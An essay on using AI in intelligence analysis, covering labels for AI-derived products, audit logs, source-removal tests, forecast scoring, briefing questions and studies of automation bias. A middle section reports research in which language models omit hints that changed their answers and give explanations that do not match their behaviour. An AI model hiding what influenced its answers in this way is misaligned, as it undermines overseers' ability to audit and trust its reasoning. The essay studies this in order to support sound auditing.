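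### What a label tells a reader

In an invented example, an agency puts the label "AI was used" on 900 reports. For 800 of them, software translated or searched and a person checked the result, and 40 of those reports (5 per cent) are wrong. Nobody checked the other 100, and 20 of those (20 per cent) are wrong. A leader who sees only this label faces an error rate of 60 in 900, or about 7 per cent. If the label also showed whether anyone had checked the work, she would know whether the rate was 5 or 20 per cent.

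The general label therefore hides the most useful distinction, and it gets worse as AI spreads. Once nearly every product carries the same words, they give a reader no reason to question one warning more than another. More specific wording would help, as these versions for the launcher warning show:

| Label | What the leader can work out |
|---|---|
| AI was used | Software did something at some stage |
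| Machine-generated: image interpretation | Software, not an analyst, found the vehicles |
| Detector version 4 found the vehicles. No analyst has opened the image. Not tested under cloud. Questions: imagery duty desk | Which part to doubt, why, and whom to call |

The third label takes about ten seconds to read. Most of it would fit the scheme in section 706, which requires a label to name the system, the task and a contact. But section 706 does not require the label to show whether a person checked the output or how the system performed in similar conditions. It also suggests the agency's chief AI officer as a possible contact, who could probably explain the detector in general. A leader who has to decide within a few hours needs a contact who can open this particular image before then.

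One objection is that labels single out machines unfairly, since people also make serious mistakes and nobody puts an error rate on an analyst. An old map and an officer's mistake, for example, led to the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. The objection is a good reason not to treat "machine-generated" as a synonym for unreliable. It is weaker against labels that describe checks, because a label such as "One analyst identified the vehicles. Nobody has confirmed it" could be used for human work too.

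Detailed labels also have drawbacks. An adversary who learned that the detector had not been tested under cloud would move launchers on cloudy days. An agency could keep the test results in a restricted file and print only "limits apply in current weather" on the label, which would still prompt readers to ask what the limits are. Analysts would need time to fill in the parts that software can't, particularly whether someone had examined an image or merely clicked to accept it. Readers may also distrust sound evidence because of a label, or stop noticing labels.

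The hardest part is keeping the label with the information as it is rewritten. Whitworth's template surrounds an image product, so it is lost when an all-source analyst reduces that product to one sentence and a language model shortens her assessment for the briefer. ICD 505 would require a new notice if the software had substantially influenced the new text, but someone would have to remember that it had. In 2002 the phrase "we judge that" was lost between a classified estimate and a public paper. A line about a detector could disappear just as easily, and the president would then hear only that launchers were leaving the garrison.

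## Whether AI-assisted analysis is easier to audit

Auditing an assessment means working out how its authors reached a judgment, which evidence they relied on, and whether that evidence was good enough. If the label on the launcher warning states that no analyst has opened the image, for example, an auditor should be able to check that against a record and find out what the analyst relied on instead. Supporters of AI expect auditing to become much easier, because software can record its work in far more detail than a person can.

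### What a system can record

With a paper file, an auditor gets the finished assessment, perhaps a few drafts, and whatever the analyst remembers. A system built for auditing could store every search, every passage it retrieved, the model version and every edit. An auditor might find that the model's first draft mentioned last year's exercise and that the analyst deleted the sentence, and could then ask the analyst about the deletion.

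The practitioners who described their system in The Cipher Brief record how much weight an analyst gives each report, so that when a judgment proves wrong, somebody can trace the failure to a particular weight. They accept that this alone doesn't make analysts more accurate. Researchers have already scored Canadian analysts' forecasts and American intelligence estimates, so the practitioners overstate their case when they claim that their system makes accuracy measurable for the first time in history. But a system that stores every estimate as the analyst makes it could make such scoring routine instead of an occasional research project.

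The Cipher Brief's opinion piece *Case for Analytic Tradecraft Reform* argues that sourcing standards should cover prompts and the reasons for choosing a model, and that analysts should use AI to test rival explanations. If the system stored each test, an auditor could see which explanations the analyst had considered and which reports fitted them badly.

A 2026 article in Studies in Intelligence, the CIA's professional journal, shows why a log would help. Kenneth Malphurs, a senior CIA analyst, had an AI model compare a 1960 article about computers with today's debate about AI and help write up the results. He explains in a note on his method that he tested arguments, rejected language that felt wrong and made the final edits himself. The note is more candid than most, but it doesn't name the model or reproduce the prompts, and a reader can't tell which sentences the model first drafted.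 A log could provide all of this information. Malphurs also found that the model tended to make everything sound slightly more complete than it was, so an auditor would want to see which doubts the analyst had put back.

### Removing one source at a time

The strongest argument for AI is that software can repeat an analysis without one of its sources. An analyst can't forget what a source said. An agency could give the other reports to a colleague who doesn't know about that source, but that takes hours and a spare analyst.

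Suppose the chance of combat preparation starts at 10 per cent, or odds of 1 to 9. The cloudy image multiplies the odds by only 1.5, because vehicles leaving for an exercise would look much the same. The radio call about fuel trucks multiplies them by 2.25 and the story about cancelled leave by 4. If the three are independent, the odds become 13.5 to 9, or 60 per cent. Removing each in turn gives:

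| Evidence used | Chance of combat preparation | ICD 203 term |
|---|---|---|
| All three sources | 60% | Likely |
| Without the image | 50% | Roughly even chance |
| Without the radio call | 40% | Unlikely |
| Without the relative's story | 27% | Unlikely |

The judgment depends mainly on the relative's story. A leader would probably have guessed that it depended on the satellite image, because the image is the most impressive of the three pieces of evidence and the only one she can look at. She now knows to ask how the relative learned about the cancelled leave.

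The test works only if the software removes the source and everything made from it. If a friendly service's version of the relative's story stays in the database, the estimate will hardly change, and the auditor will conclude that it doesn't depend on the relative. The same problem arises with the image if the merged track remains. The software could use lineage records of the kind that PROV describes to find what else to delete.

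Removing sources also does not test the starting assumption. If the analyst had started at 5 per cent instead of 10, she would have reached only 42 per cent with the same three sources. That change matters about as much as removing the radio call, so a thorough audit would vary the starting figure too.

### Scoring judgments against events

Once an agency has recorded its probabilities, it can score them with the Brier score, the squared gap between the stated probability and what happened. For a stated 60 per cent chance of attack, the calculation is:

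- The brigade attacks: (0.60 − 1)² = 0.16
- The brigade does not attack: (0.60 − 0)² = 0.36

A few scores are not enough to judge an analyst. Suppose the true chance of attack is 60 per cent, and one analyst says 60 while another says 100. Six times out of ten, the second analyst gets a perfect score of zero and beats the first. Over many such cases she averages 0.40 and the first analyst 0.24, where lower is better, but an agency that scored only one crisis would usually promote the wrong analyst. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026), which compared models' estimates with events in a real crisis, gives a similar warning. Some models tended to give estimates of 95 or 100 per cent, which can make them look better than they are when the prediction comes true.

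Warnings are especially hard to score because leaders act on them. If the president calls the hostile leader and the brigade withdraws, the warning may have prevented a war, but the analyst still gets a score of 0.36. An agency could also score smaller claims, such as "the other units in the exercise will leave by midnight". These resolve quickly, so it could collect hundreds in a year. But skill at predicting convoy movements may not carry over to judging intentions.

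### What a model leaves out of its explanation

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, in what researchers call a chain of thought. A log that includes this text seems to be what an auditor needs. Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if it reflects what produced the answer. They often test this by asking a question twice, the second time with a hint towards a particular answer. If the model switches to the hinted answer, they check whether it mentions the hint.

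In 2025 Chen and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged hints that had changed its answers 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39 per cent of the time. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended the test to 12 open-weight models, using 498 multiple-choice questions and six kinds of hint in 41,832 runs. These models acknowledged the hints between 39.7 and 89.9 per cent of the time. The average was 53.9 per cent when the hint was the user's own suggestion, which is the kind of hint an analyst gives by typing "I think this is an exercise".

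Young also searched for keywords acknowledging the hint and found them in about 87.5 per cent of the models' reasoning but only 28.6 per cent of their final answers. An agency that stores only the answers would therefore lose most of these acknowledgements. The exact rates are uncertain because three ways of classifying the same 10,276 responses gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

The problem may be worse when material comes through searches, which is how intelligence systems mostly take it in. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 open-weight models on questions such as how a county board should vote on resettling Afghan refugees. The models also received identically worded evidence of the user's political or ethical leanings, either in the user's message or as the result of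 a tool call. When an answer matched those leanings, every model was less likely to write that it was tailoring the answer if the evidence came through the tool. The gap ranged from 8 to 77 percentage points.

Some of those answers may have matched the user's view by chance, because there were only two sides and the models took the user's about half the time. If the user's leanings didn't affect an answer, there was no influence to disclose. The researchers reduced this problem by using only cases in which the model took no firm position without the evidence, but they probably didn't remove it. Still, if an intelligence agency's system can search an office's email and finds the national security adviser calling the launchers a bluff, its answer could lean the same way without the log showing the email's influence.

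Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that an explanation that leaves out a hint may be incomplete rather than false. In hint tests on three small models, at least 80 per cent of the explanations counted as unfaithful. When they replaced the reasoning in those cases with three dots, more than 20 per cent of the answers changed in many settings, so the reasoning had influenced those answers even though it omitted the hint. They also sampled many explanations for each question. When the hint was a professor's opinion, one model had a nearly 90 per cent chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 attempts, though the other two stayed below 50 per cent. When the hint was in formatting or metadata, more attempts made a mention little more likely.

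The best evidence in favour of models' explanations comes from Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They reasoned that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in a similar case. They asked 18 models for yes-or-no judgments, such as whether a patient had heart disease, and had five other models predict the answer for a slightly different patient, with and without the explanation. Their measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

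gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If predictions are right 70 per cent of the time without the explanation and 79 per cent with it, the explanation has removed 9 of the 30 percentage points of error, a gain of 30 per cent. The 18 models scored between 11 and 37 per cent. A model's own explanations also helped more than those written by other models, including stronger ones, which suggests that a model has some information about itself that outsiders lack.

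But between 5 and 15 per cent of the explanations led all five predicting models to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue into four men when swerving would have killed four women, and its explanation cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved. An auditor who read only the first explanation would have found a clear, reasonable rule and could not have known that the model did not follow it.

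Agencies can't yet look up how their own model performs. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) found in November that no leading developer reports a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests. An agency can still use the model's explanation as a lead. If the model attributes its launcher judgment to the fuel trucks, an auditor can remove the radio call and then the relative's story, and see which removal changes the estimate more.

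### When the same question gets different answers

Rerunning an analysis is informative only if the same input gives the same answer. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) gave eight models the same prompts about crises, running each prompt five times per model. A model's five answers all agreed on 43 per cent of the prompts, ranging from 25 per cent for DeepSeek to 72 per cent for Gemini. On 11 per cent, the same model chose no escalation in at least one run and a nuclear option in another.

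Part of the variation is deliberate, because models normally pick each word with some randomness. Engineers can turn this off by setting the "temperature" to zero, but Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains that commercial services still give varying answers. *GYROval* (2026) recounts that the lab got 80 different responses from 1,000 runs of a large open-weight model at that setting. According to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), the main cause is that servers process different users' requests together in batches. The size of the batch changes the order in which the computer adds numbers, and therefore how it rounds them.

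Modified software can make a model's responses repeatable. In one test, all 1,000 responses were identical, but the system lost roughly a third of its capacity. An intelligence agency that runs its own models could accept that loss for important assessments. A repeatable answer may still be wrong, and it can hide how close the model came to giving a different one. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that the computing effects that make responses vary hardly matter when the next word is nearly certain, but matter much more when its probability is between 20 and 80 per cent.

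Results look steadier in other tests. In *Comparing Large Language Models on Scrum Certification-Style Questions* (2026), which used a project-management exam, a model's score varied by at most 1.6 points across five repetitions. But the total can stay the same while individual answers change, and a president needs an answer to a single question. Consistency also depends on the type of question. In *Large Language Models as Supervised Extraction Assistants* (2026), DeepSeek answered the same 44 questions about a paper eight times. Factual answers, such as the publication reference, were very similar, while explanations of cause and effect varied more. An auditor should therefore expect a list of reports to be easier to reproduce than the reasoning built on it.

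Suppose identical runs of the launcher test give estimates with a standard deviation of 8 points. The difference between two single runs then has a standard deviation of about 11 points, so the 10-point drop after removing the image could easily be chance. Averaging 16 runs of each version reduces the standard deviation of the difference to about 3 points, which takes 64 runs for four versions. *Thought Branches* (2025) proposes a finer version of the same idea, in which researchers restart a model at different points in its reasoning to find where a hint changed the answer.

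An agency can rerun an AI-assisted analysis only if the model that produced it is still available. Vendors retire old models, and *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) warns that they also change the systems behind a service without announcing it. The paper therefore recommends that researchers archive the raw outputs. An agency that did so could prove what the model wrote, but would need its own copy of the model to find out later what it would have written if a piece of information had been left out.

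### How well people explain themselves

Human analysts may also give unreliable accounts of their own reasoning. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers chose the best of four pairs of nylon stockings that were in fact identical. The shoppers chose the pair on the far right 40 per cent of the time and the pair on the far left 12 per cent. Nobody gave position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied that it had influenced them when asked. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain their choices with a plausible theory, much like the one a stranger would come up with.

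Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller replied in 1978 that some of these effects appear only when researchers compare whole groups, so no individual could have noticed them. Choosing stockings also takes much less thought than writing an assessment. An analyst who spent a day on the launchers can probably remember why she rejected the exercise theory, but she may not know that she gave the relative's story more weight because she read it first.

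After a failure, an analyst has a reputation to protect. Official inquiries have done best when they had written records. The investigators of the Iraq estimate could follow its wording from draft to draft, but they couldn't establish whether anyone had warned the CIA's director about Curveball, because any warning would have been spoken. After the Belgrade bombing, officers remembered the same telephone call differently. An AI system's log would not have captured either conversation, but it would have recorded any search for Curveball's reports and might have shown if nobody had searched for them.

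People and models both leave incomplete records of how they reached a judgment. A person's account of her reasons can be wrong, but an inquiry can question her under oath and compare her answers with her colleagues'. An inquiry can question a model too, but *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that a model's explanations can change between identical runs. However, an agency can repeat a model's work under altered conditions, which it can never do with a person's. People often claim after the event that they would have known anyway, but hindsight can't affect a rerun if the agency has kept the old model and data.

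### An auditor with months and a leader with minutes

A leader who has to respond to the launchers that morning can use almost none of the system's log, although an inspector could use all of it later. Suppose the system retrieved 300 passages of 150 words each, and the model wrote ten drafts of 500 words each. Reading the log at 250 words a minute would take more than three hours, and the reader would need access to every compartment the system had searched.

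Faster software won't necessarily leave more time for checking. The Cipher Brief's *AI Is Speeding Up Intelligence but Not the System Around It* argues that rigorous analysis is harder to speed up than the handling of images, intercepts and public material. Agencies are also under pressure to deliver sooner. Schlickenmaier warns in *Software-Defined Intelligence* that agencies could become obsolete if they don't change.

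The claim that AI makes analysis easier to audit would be true if an agency kept at least:

- An unaltered copy of every report the system used, with one code for each original source, so that an auditor can remove all of the relative's reports together.
- The prompts, settings, model version and full output of every run, including the drafts that the analyst rejected.
- A list of what the system retrieved but left out, and of the collections it couldn't search.
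- A working copy of the model, for as long as anyone might question the assessment.
- The analyst's own estimate and main reason from before she read the model's draft, and her changes afterwards.
- The result of removing each source, averaged over enough runs to separate it from chance.
- A statement of what would prove the judgment right or wrong, and by what date.
- The name of someone outside the analyst's office who can open the whole record and has time to read it.

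Most of this requires little beyond storage and computing. The analyst's first estimate is the item most likely to go missing in a crisis, and without it an auditor can't tell whether the analyst reached the judgment herself or accepted the model's.

The source-removal test helps the leader only if the agency runs it before the briefing. The briefer can then say in one sentence that the estimate is 60 per cent but falls to 27 per cent without a story that one source heard from a relative.

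## Questioning a briefing under time pressure

Suppose a president has ten minutes to consider the launcher warning. Her briefer has told her that the brigade is likely preparing for combat, and her defence secretary wants to put the bombers on alert. She can ask six questions in that time if the answers are short.

| Question | A good answer | An evasive answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1. What did anyone actually observe, and when? | "Long vehicles outside the base, nine hours ago, through cloud. One radio call asking for fuel trucks. One man's story about cancelled leave." | "The brigade is dispersing." |
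| 2. How many independent sources are there? | "Three. A foreign service also reported the cancelled leave, but it got that from the same man." | "Several streams of reporting agree." |
| 3. What did software do, and who checked it? | "A detector found the vehicles. No analyst had opened the image until I asked. One is looking at it now." | "The system is highly accurate." |
| 4. Who disagrees, and why? | "Some of our analysts expect an exercise, because the brigade left in the same week last year. One of them is on the phone." | "There is broad agreement." |
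| 5. What would change the judgment? | "We would put it much lower if the other units in the exercise had moved too." | "We are watching closely." |
| 6. What would waiting cost? | "A radar satellite passes over in two hours. Until then the bombers are more exposed, but their crews can start preparing." | "Every minute counts." |

A briefer can answer any of these questions well by saying, "I don't know, but she does, and I have her number." An evasive briefer gives an adjective or a conclusion when the president needs a name or a figure.

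The president starts by asking about the observation because briefers tend to start with the conclusion, and every later answer depends on what somebody saw or heard. Kennedy did much the same when he asked his photo expert how he knew the picture showed a missile. The president then asks how many sources there are, because that determines how much weight the observations deserve. If three reports of cancelled leave all come from one man, they raise the chance of combat preparation to 31 per cent, rather than the 88 per cent that three independent reports would give.

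The answer about software can change the first two answers. The "long vehicles" may be a detector's label, and a radar contact may already be part of the track it is supposed to confirm. If the briefer quotes an accuracy rate, the president should ask how often a detection at this garrison is right, because even if a detector finds 95 per cent of launchers, most of its detections can still be false. Asking about software early also saves time, since an imagery analyst can open the picture while the conversation continues.

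By the fourth question, the leader knows what evidence the two sides are arguing about. She should ask for their views before giving her own, or the dissenters may soften theirs. With the fifth question, she turns the disagreement into something that somebody can check. The sixth has to come last because she can estimate what could be lost by waiting only once she knows how long the check will take and what it might show.

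This order is for when she has hours to decide. If the briefer were reporting missiles in flight, she would need to know the deadline first, and might have time only to ask whether the sensors themselves had detected a launch. Briefers will also learn which questions to expect, and "three independent sources" could become a stock answer. A follow-up such as "who told you that?" is harder to prepare for.

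### Acting now or waiting two hours

Answering the last question takes some arithmetic, which the president's staff could do in a minute. Suppose they score the harm of each possible outcome, using figures invented here for illustration. Failing to act before a real attack scores 100. Putting the bombers on alert over an exercise scores 40, because the other side may respond with an alert of its own. Acting before a real attack, but two hours late, scores 10. Acting promptly before an attack, or doing nothing during an exercise, scores 0.

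If the chance of combat preparation is 60 per cent, the expected loss is 16 (0.4 × 40) from acting now and 60 (0.6 × 100) from doing nothing.

The third option is to wait for the radar satellite, which can show whether the other units have moved. Suppose its image points to combat 90 per cent of the time if the brigade is preparing for combat, and 20 per cent of the time if it is on an exercise. The president will act only if the image points to combat.

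- If the brigade is preparing for combat: 0.6 × (0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 100) = 11.4
- If it is on an exercise: 0.4 × 0.2 × 40 = 3.2

Waiting therefore costs 14.6, slightly less than acting now. The result depends heavily on the starting estimate:

| Chance of combat preparation | Act now | Do nothing | Wait for the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27% | 29.2 | 27.0 | 11.0 |
| 60% | 16.0 | 60.0 | 14.6 |
| 75% | 10.0 | 75.0 | 16.3 |

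The first row gives the estimate without the relative's story. If the president doubts that story, waiting has less than half the expected loss of either alternative. With these losses, acting becomes better than waiting when the estimate rises above about 63 per cent. If she were told only "likely", she would not know whether the estimate was above or below that figure.

The check has to be independent. Running the detector on the same image again would indicate combat regardless of what the brigade was doing. The president would then act two hours late in every case, with an expected loss of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 40, or 22, which is worse than acting at once.

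She can also reduce the harm from waiting by having the bomber crews prepare quietly in the meantime. If this halves the harm from the delay itself to 5, the total harm from waiting falls to 11.9.

The same method gives a different answer for a strike on the launchers. Suppose the harm from a mistaken strike is scored at 1,000, because it could start a war, and the other scores stay the same. After an image that points to combat, there is still a 13 per cent chance that the brigade is on an exercise. From that risk alone, the average harm from striking would be about 130, compared with 87 from doing nothing.

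The arithmetic is useful because it shows which number the decision depends on, even though nobody can measure a war on a scale of 100 and a defence secretary who wants to act could choose numbers that favour acting. At 60 per cent, acting now becomes the better choice once a two-hour delay does more than about 12.6 points of harm. Someone who says every minute counts is making a claim about the harm from delay, and the president can ask for the reasons behind it.

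### What senior officials did in the Turing Institute's exercise

Leaders don't always use the information available to them. In 2002, only a handful of legislators reportedly read past the summary of the Iraq estimate. The most direct evidence on AI comes from the Alan Turing Institute's 2024 study, in which Hughes and colleagues interviewed 30 analysts and officials and ran their simulated crisis with 16 senior officials.

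The officials in the exercise were wary of AI-derived material, but only a minority asked technical questions, such as how developers had trained the system or how it had performed in the past. They trusted AI more to identify events than to explain causes. In the launcher case, that would mean trusting software more to find the vehicles than to explain why they had left, which seems sensible.

Technical detail helped the officials with expertise, who led the discussion, but the others could not follow parts of it. One participant knew so little about AI that they did not feel confident enough to decide. This kind of hesitation is much less useful than deciding to wait for a particular check, because nobody can tell from it what they need to find out.

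Hughes and colleagues therefore recommended plain assessments for everyone, with technical details on request, and basic training for decision-makers. They also proposed short, optional expert briefings immediately before high-stakes meetings, and a formal programme to accredit AI systems. They thought the briefings might become unnecessary as officials grew more comfortable with AI, but this is questionable because officials can become comfortable with a system that still fails in cloudy conditions.

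The Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA) published *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) eleven months after Hughes and colleagues called for PHIA guidance on AI, but it does not mention AI. It does help with the fifth question. Analysts rate their confidence based on their information, the rigour of their analysis and how complex or volatile the situation is. They also explain what is causing the remaining uncertainty and, where appropriate, how they could reduce it. PHIA's general standards, published the same day (PHIA, 2025), call for full references.

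Analysts' training still seems incomplete. In June 2026, *All-Source Intelligence Analysts as Confident Consumers of AI-Enabled Outputs* argued that analysts urgently needed basic AI literacy, though not the skills to build the tools. The Turing Institute's security centre, CETaS, has worked with the American think tank SCSP on a plan for future warning systems. Their *Applying AI to Strategic Warning* concedes that current systems struggle to predict unforeseen crises reliably.

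### How soldiers and officers respond to AI advice

Researchers have tested reliance on AI with larger groups of military personnel. They worry mainly about automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice too readily. The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, can also kill people. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives the example of the USS Vincennes, whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after rejecting correct information from the ship's combat system.

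Kahn and colleagues tested 236 US Army cadets at West Point in May 2025. Each cadet had ten seconds or less to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. The cadets then received advice, supposedly from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answers. The comparison group was 702 young people with some university education, taken from *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), a study of 9,000 adults in nine countries.

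When the AI's advice was wrong in the easier rounds, the cadets switched to it an estimated 8.3 per cent of the time, compared with 18.2 per cent for the public. Military training may explain the gap, but the groups also differed in nationality and in how much they knew about AI, and the public had taken the test three years earlier.

Both groups also reportedly rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials, but this figure is probably too high. The 516 cadet trials are about as many as all the easier rounds with AI advice, so they seem to include cases where cadets had already answered correctly and had no reason to change their answer.

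The cadets changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of trials when told that the adviser had been extensively tested and trained, and in 4.6 per cent when told that testing and training were still under way. The public hardly distinguished between the two, at 11.7 and 11.4 per cent. The cadets' results suggest that future officers would use a good answer to the third question. But the researchers had randomised whether the advice was right, so the claim about testing had no connection with the adviser's accuracy.

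Higher-ranking officers also say that such information matters to them. For *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) asked officers at two American war colleges in October 2023 how much they would trust various military AI systems. On a scale from 0 to 1, average trust was 0.70 for the most precise systems and 0.59 for the least precise. It was 0.68 for systems that shared control with people and 0.59 for fully autonomous ones. The officers made no decisions with these systems, so they may have been describing how they think they ought to behave.

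*Black Box Warfare* (2026) came closer to real decisions. According to the abstract in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), the two experiments used a close copy of a real targeting system, and the 2,015 Israeli military personnel who took part showed strong algorithm aversion. Shereshevsky, one of the researchers, explains in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the system. The difference was largest when many civilians might die, and it disappeared when the information was more detailed.

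If explanations make people more willing to approve a machine's targets, they improve decisions only when the targets are sound. In Minab, a more detailed display based on the same outdated record could have made the school seem an even more convincing target.

Researchers writing for the Australian Army Research Centre found in realistic simulations that people may disregard an AI tool's data entirely. Press reports described Israeli operators in Gaza spending only seconds on each AI-suggested target, although Kahn and colleagues think this was probably incorrect. The experiments give little support to the idea that soldiers automatically obey machines, but participants in all of them knew they were in a study, and none tested a head of government or a fused judgment that a trusted briefer presents as the agency's own.

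### Whether labels and explanations improve decisions

Simply labelling a source as AI may have almost no effect. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people discuss a real personal dispute with a chatbot that always took their side. Telling people that the chatbot was AI had no detectable effect on any measure.

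A stronger banner warned that the chatbot might agree with people even when they were wrong. It lowered their trust slightly, by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations. But they remained about as sure that they had been right in the dispute, and about as willing to make amends, as people who saw no banner. The banner may still have had a small effect on their judgment, and findings about advice on a quarrel may not apply to intelligence about missiles. Even so, a president who reads "AI was used" could trust the assessment slightly less and still make the same decision.

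Labels can also have side effects. When only some items carry a warning, people find the unlabelled ones more credible, according to research cited in *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026). If an agency labelled the detector's image but not the machine translation of the radio call, a reader might assume that a linguist had checked the translation. *LLM or Human?* (2026) cites 13 experiments in which people who disclosed their use of AI were trusted less. An analyst who expects to be trusted less for using AI has a reason not to disclose it.

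The results for explanations are mostly disappointing. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), about 200 people made decisions with advice from an AI system. On a seven-point scale, their average confidence in their decisions was 5.78 among those who saw an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, 5.70 among those who saw an explanation of its answer, and 5.78 among those who saw neither. The groups said they relied on the AI to a similar degree. The AI's certainty had more effect on people's confidence, which averaged about 5.9 when the AI's certainty was high and 5.6 when it was low.

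Studies disagree about whether showing a system's confidence helps. *Engaging with AI* (2025) found that displaying it helped people follow correct advice and reject wrong advice, while written explanations made no significant difference. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) found that confidence only weakly predicted whether people changed their answers, and that explanation quality mattered more. Earlier research summarised in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) may reconcile these results. It found that displaying confidence can bring people's trust closer to the system's real accuracy without improving the decisions people and machines make together. This can happen when both struggle with the same cases. For example, an analyst who learns that the detector is unsure about a cloudy image may not be able to identify the vehicles either.

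*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) reviews earlier work in which cautiously worded answers made people less likely to accept advice but did not make them more accurate. People apparently became warier of right and wrong answers alike. The paper also cites evidence that people respond more to a system's observed accuracy than to its stated confidence.

A short record of past performance might therefore help a president more than a confidence score would. The briefer could say that 18 of the detector's last 20 alerts at this garrison were correct, all in clear weather. Nobody appears to have tested this comparison on national leaders.

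Someone with three minutes to question a briefing would do better to open its most important source than to count its endnotes. The studies reviewed in *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) suggest that access to sources may help people identify wrong answers, but that citations can also increase trust even when they support a claim poorly.

How sure people are of their own answer also affects whether they adopt an AI's. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) looked at 206 cases in which 27 people had first given an answer that differed from the AI's. Those least sure of their own answer adopted the AI's 82 per cent of the time, compared with 36 per cent for those most sure. The sample is small, but a president facing an unfamiliar brigade in an unfamiliar crisis would probably be closer to the least sure group.

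### Who can ask for the leader

A president can't open an image or follow a lineage record in ten minutes, so somebody should do it before the meeting. The national security adviser or a deputy is the obvious choice. In Britain, the Joint Intelligence Committee could ask the questions routinely. According to the Joint Intelligence Organisation, the committee brings together senior officials to review and endorse assessments. Hughes and colleagues suggest drawing technical help from the government's network of chief scientific advisers. In the United States, every intelligence agency must name its own chief AI officer under ODNI's *ICD 505*, so an adviser should have someone to call about the detector even if the post covering all the agencies is vacant.

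The adviser needs to tell a model score from a judgment about war, notice when two reports share a source, and know which desk produced each piece of evidence, but she doesn't need to know how to build a model. According to Kahn and colleagues, the earlier nine-country study found a pattern in automation bias like the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding. A one-hour introduction to AI could therefore make an adviser too confident unless it included practice on cases where the software was wrong.

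She also has to see everything behind the judgment, including the original image, the detector's test results and the names of the dissenting analysts. If she lacks access to even one compartment, she could miss the report that contradicts all the others. Getting her access could take longer than the crisis allows, so the president should arrange it in advance or name an officer in each agency who can check the restricted material for her.

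The president's adviser should have authority as well as access to analysts. The officer who doubted the target in Belgrade could telephone people but lacked the authority to stop the strike. The adviser should be able to call an analyst without going through the analyst's managers, and to tell the president that an assessment is not ready.

Relying on one person to question the analysts is also risky. An adviser who wants a strike may stop asking questions once the answers support it, and an official from the agency that built the detector may be slow to mention its failures. The president could reduce the risk by having a second person, from outside both the adviser's office and the agency, separately ask the analysts the same questions.

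If the adviser asks the first five questions an hour before the meeting, the president can spend most of her ten minutes on the disagreement and the risks of waiting. Her staff can estimate how long it will be until the next satellite pass, but she has to decide how much risk of missing a real attack she will accept to avoid starting a war over a military exercise.
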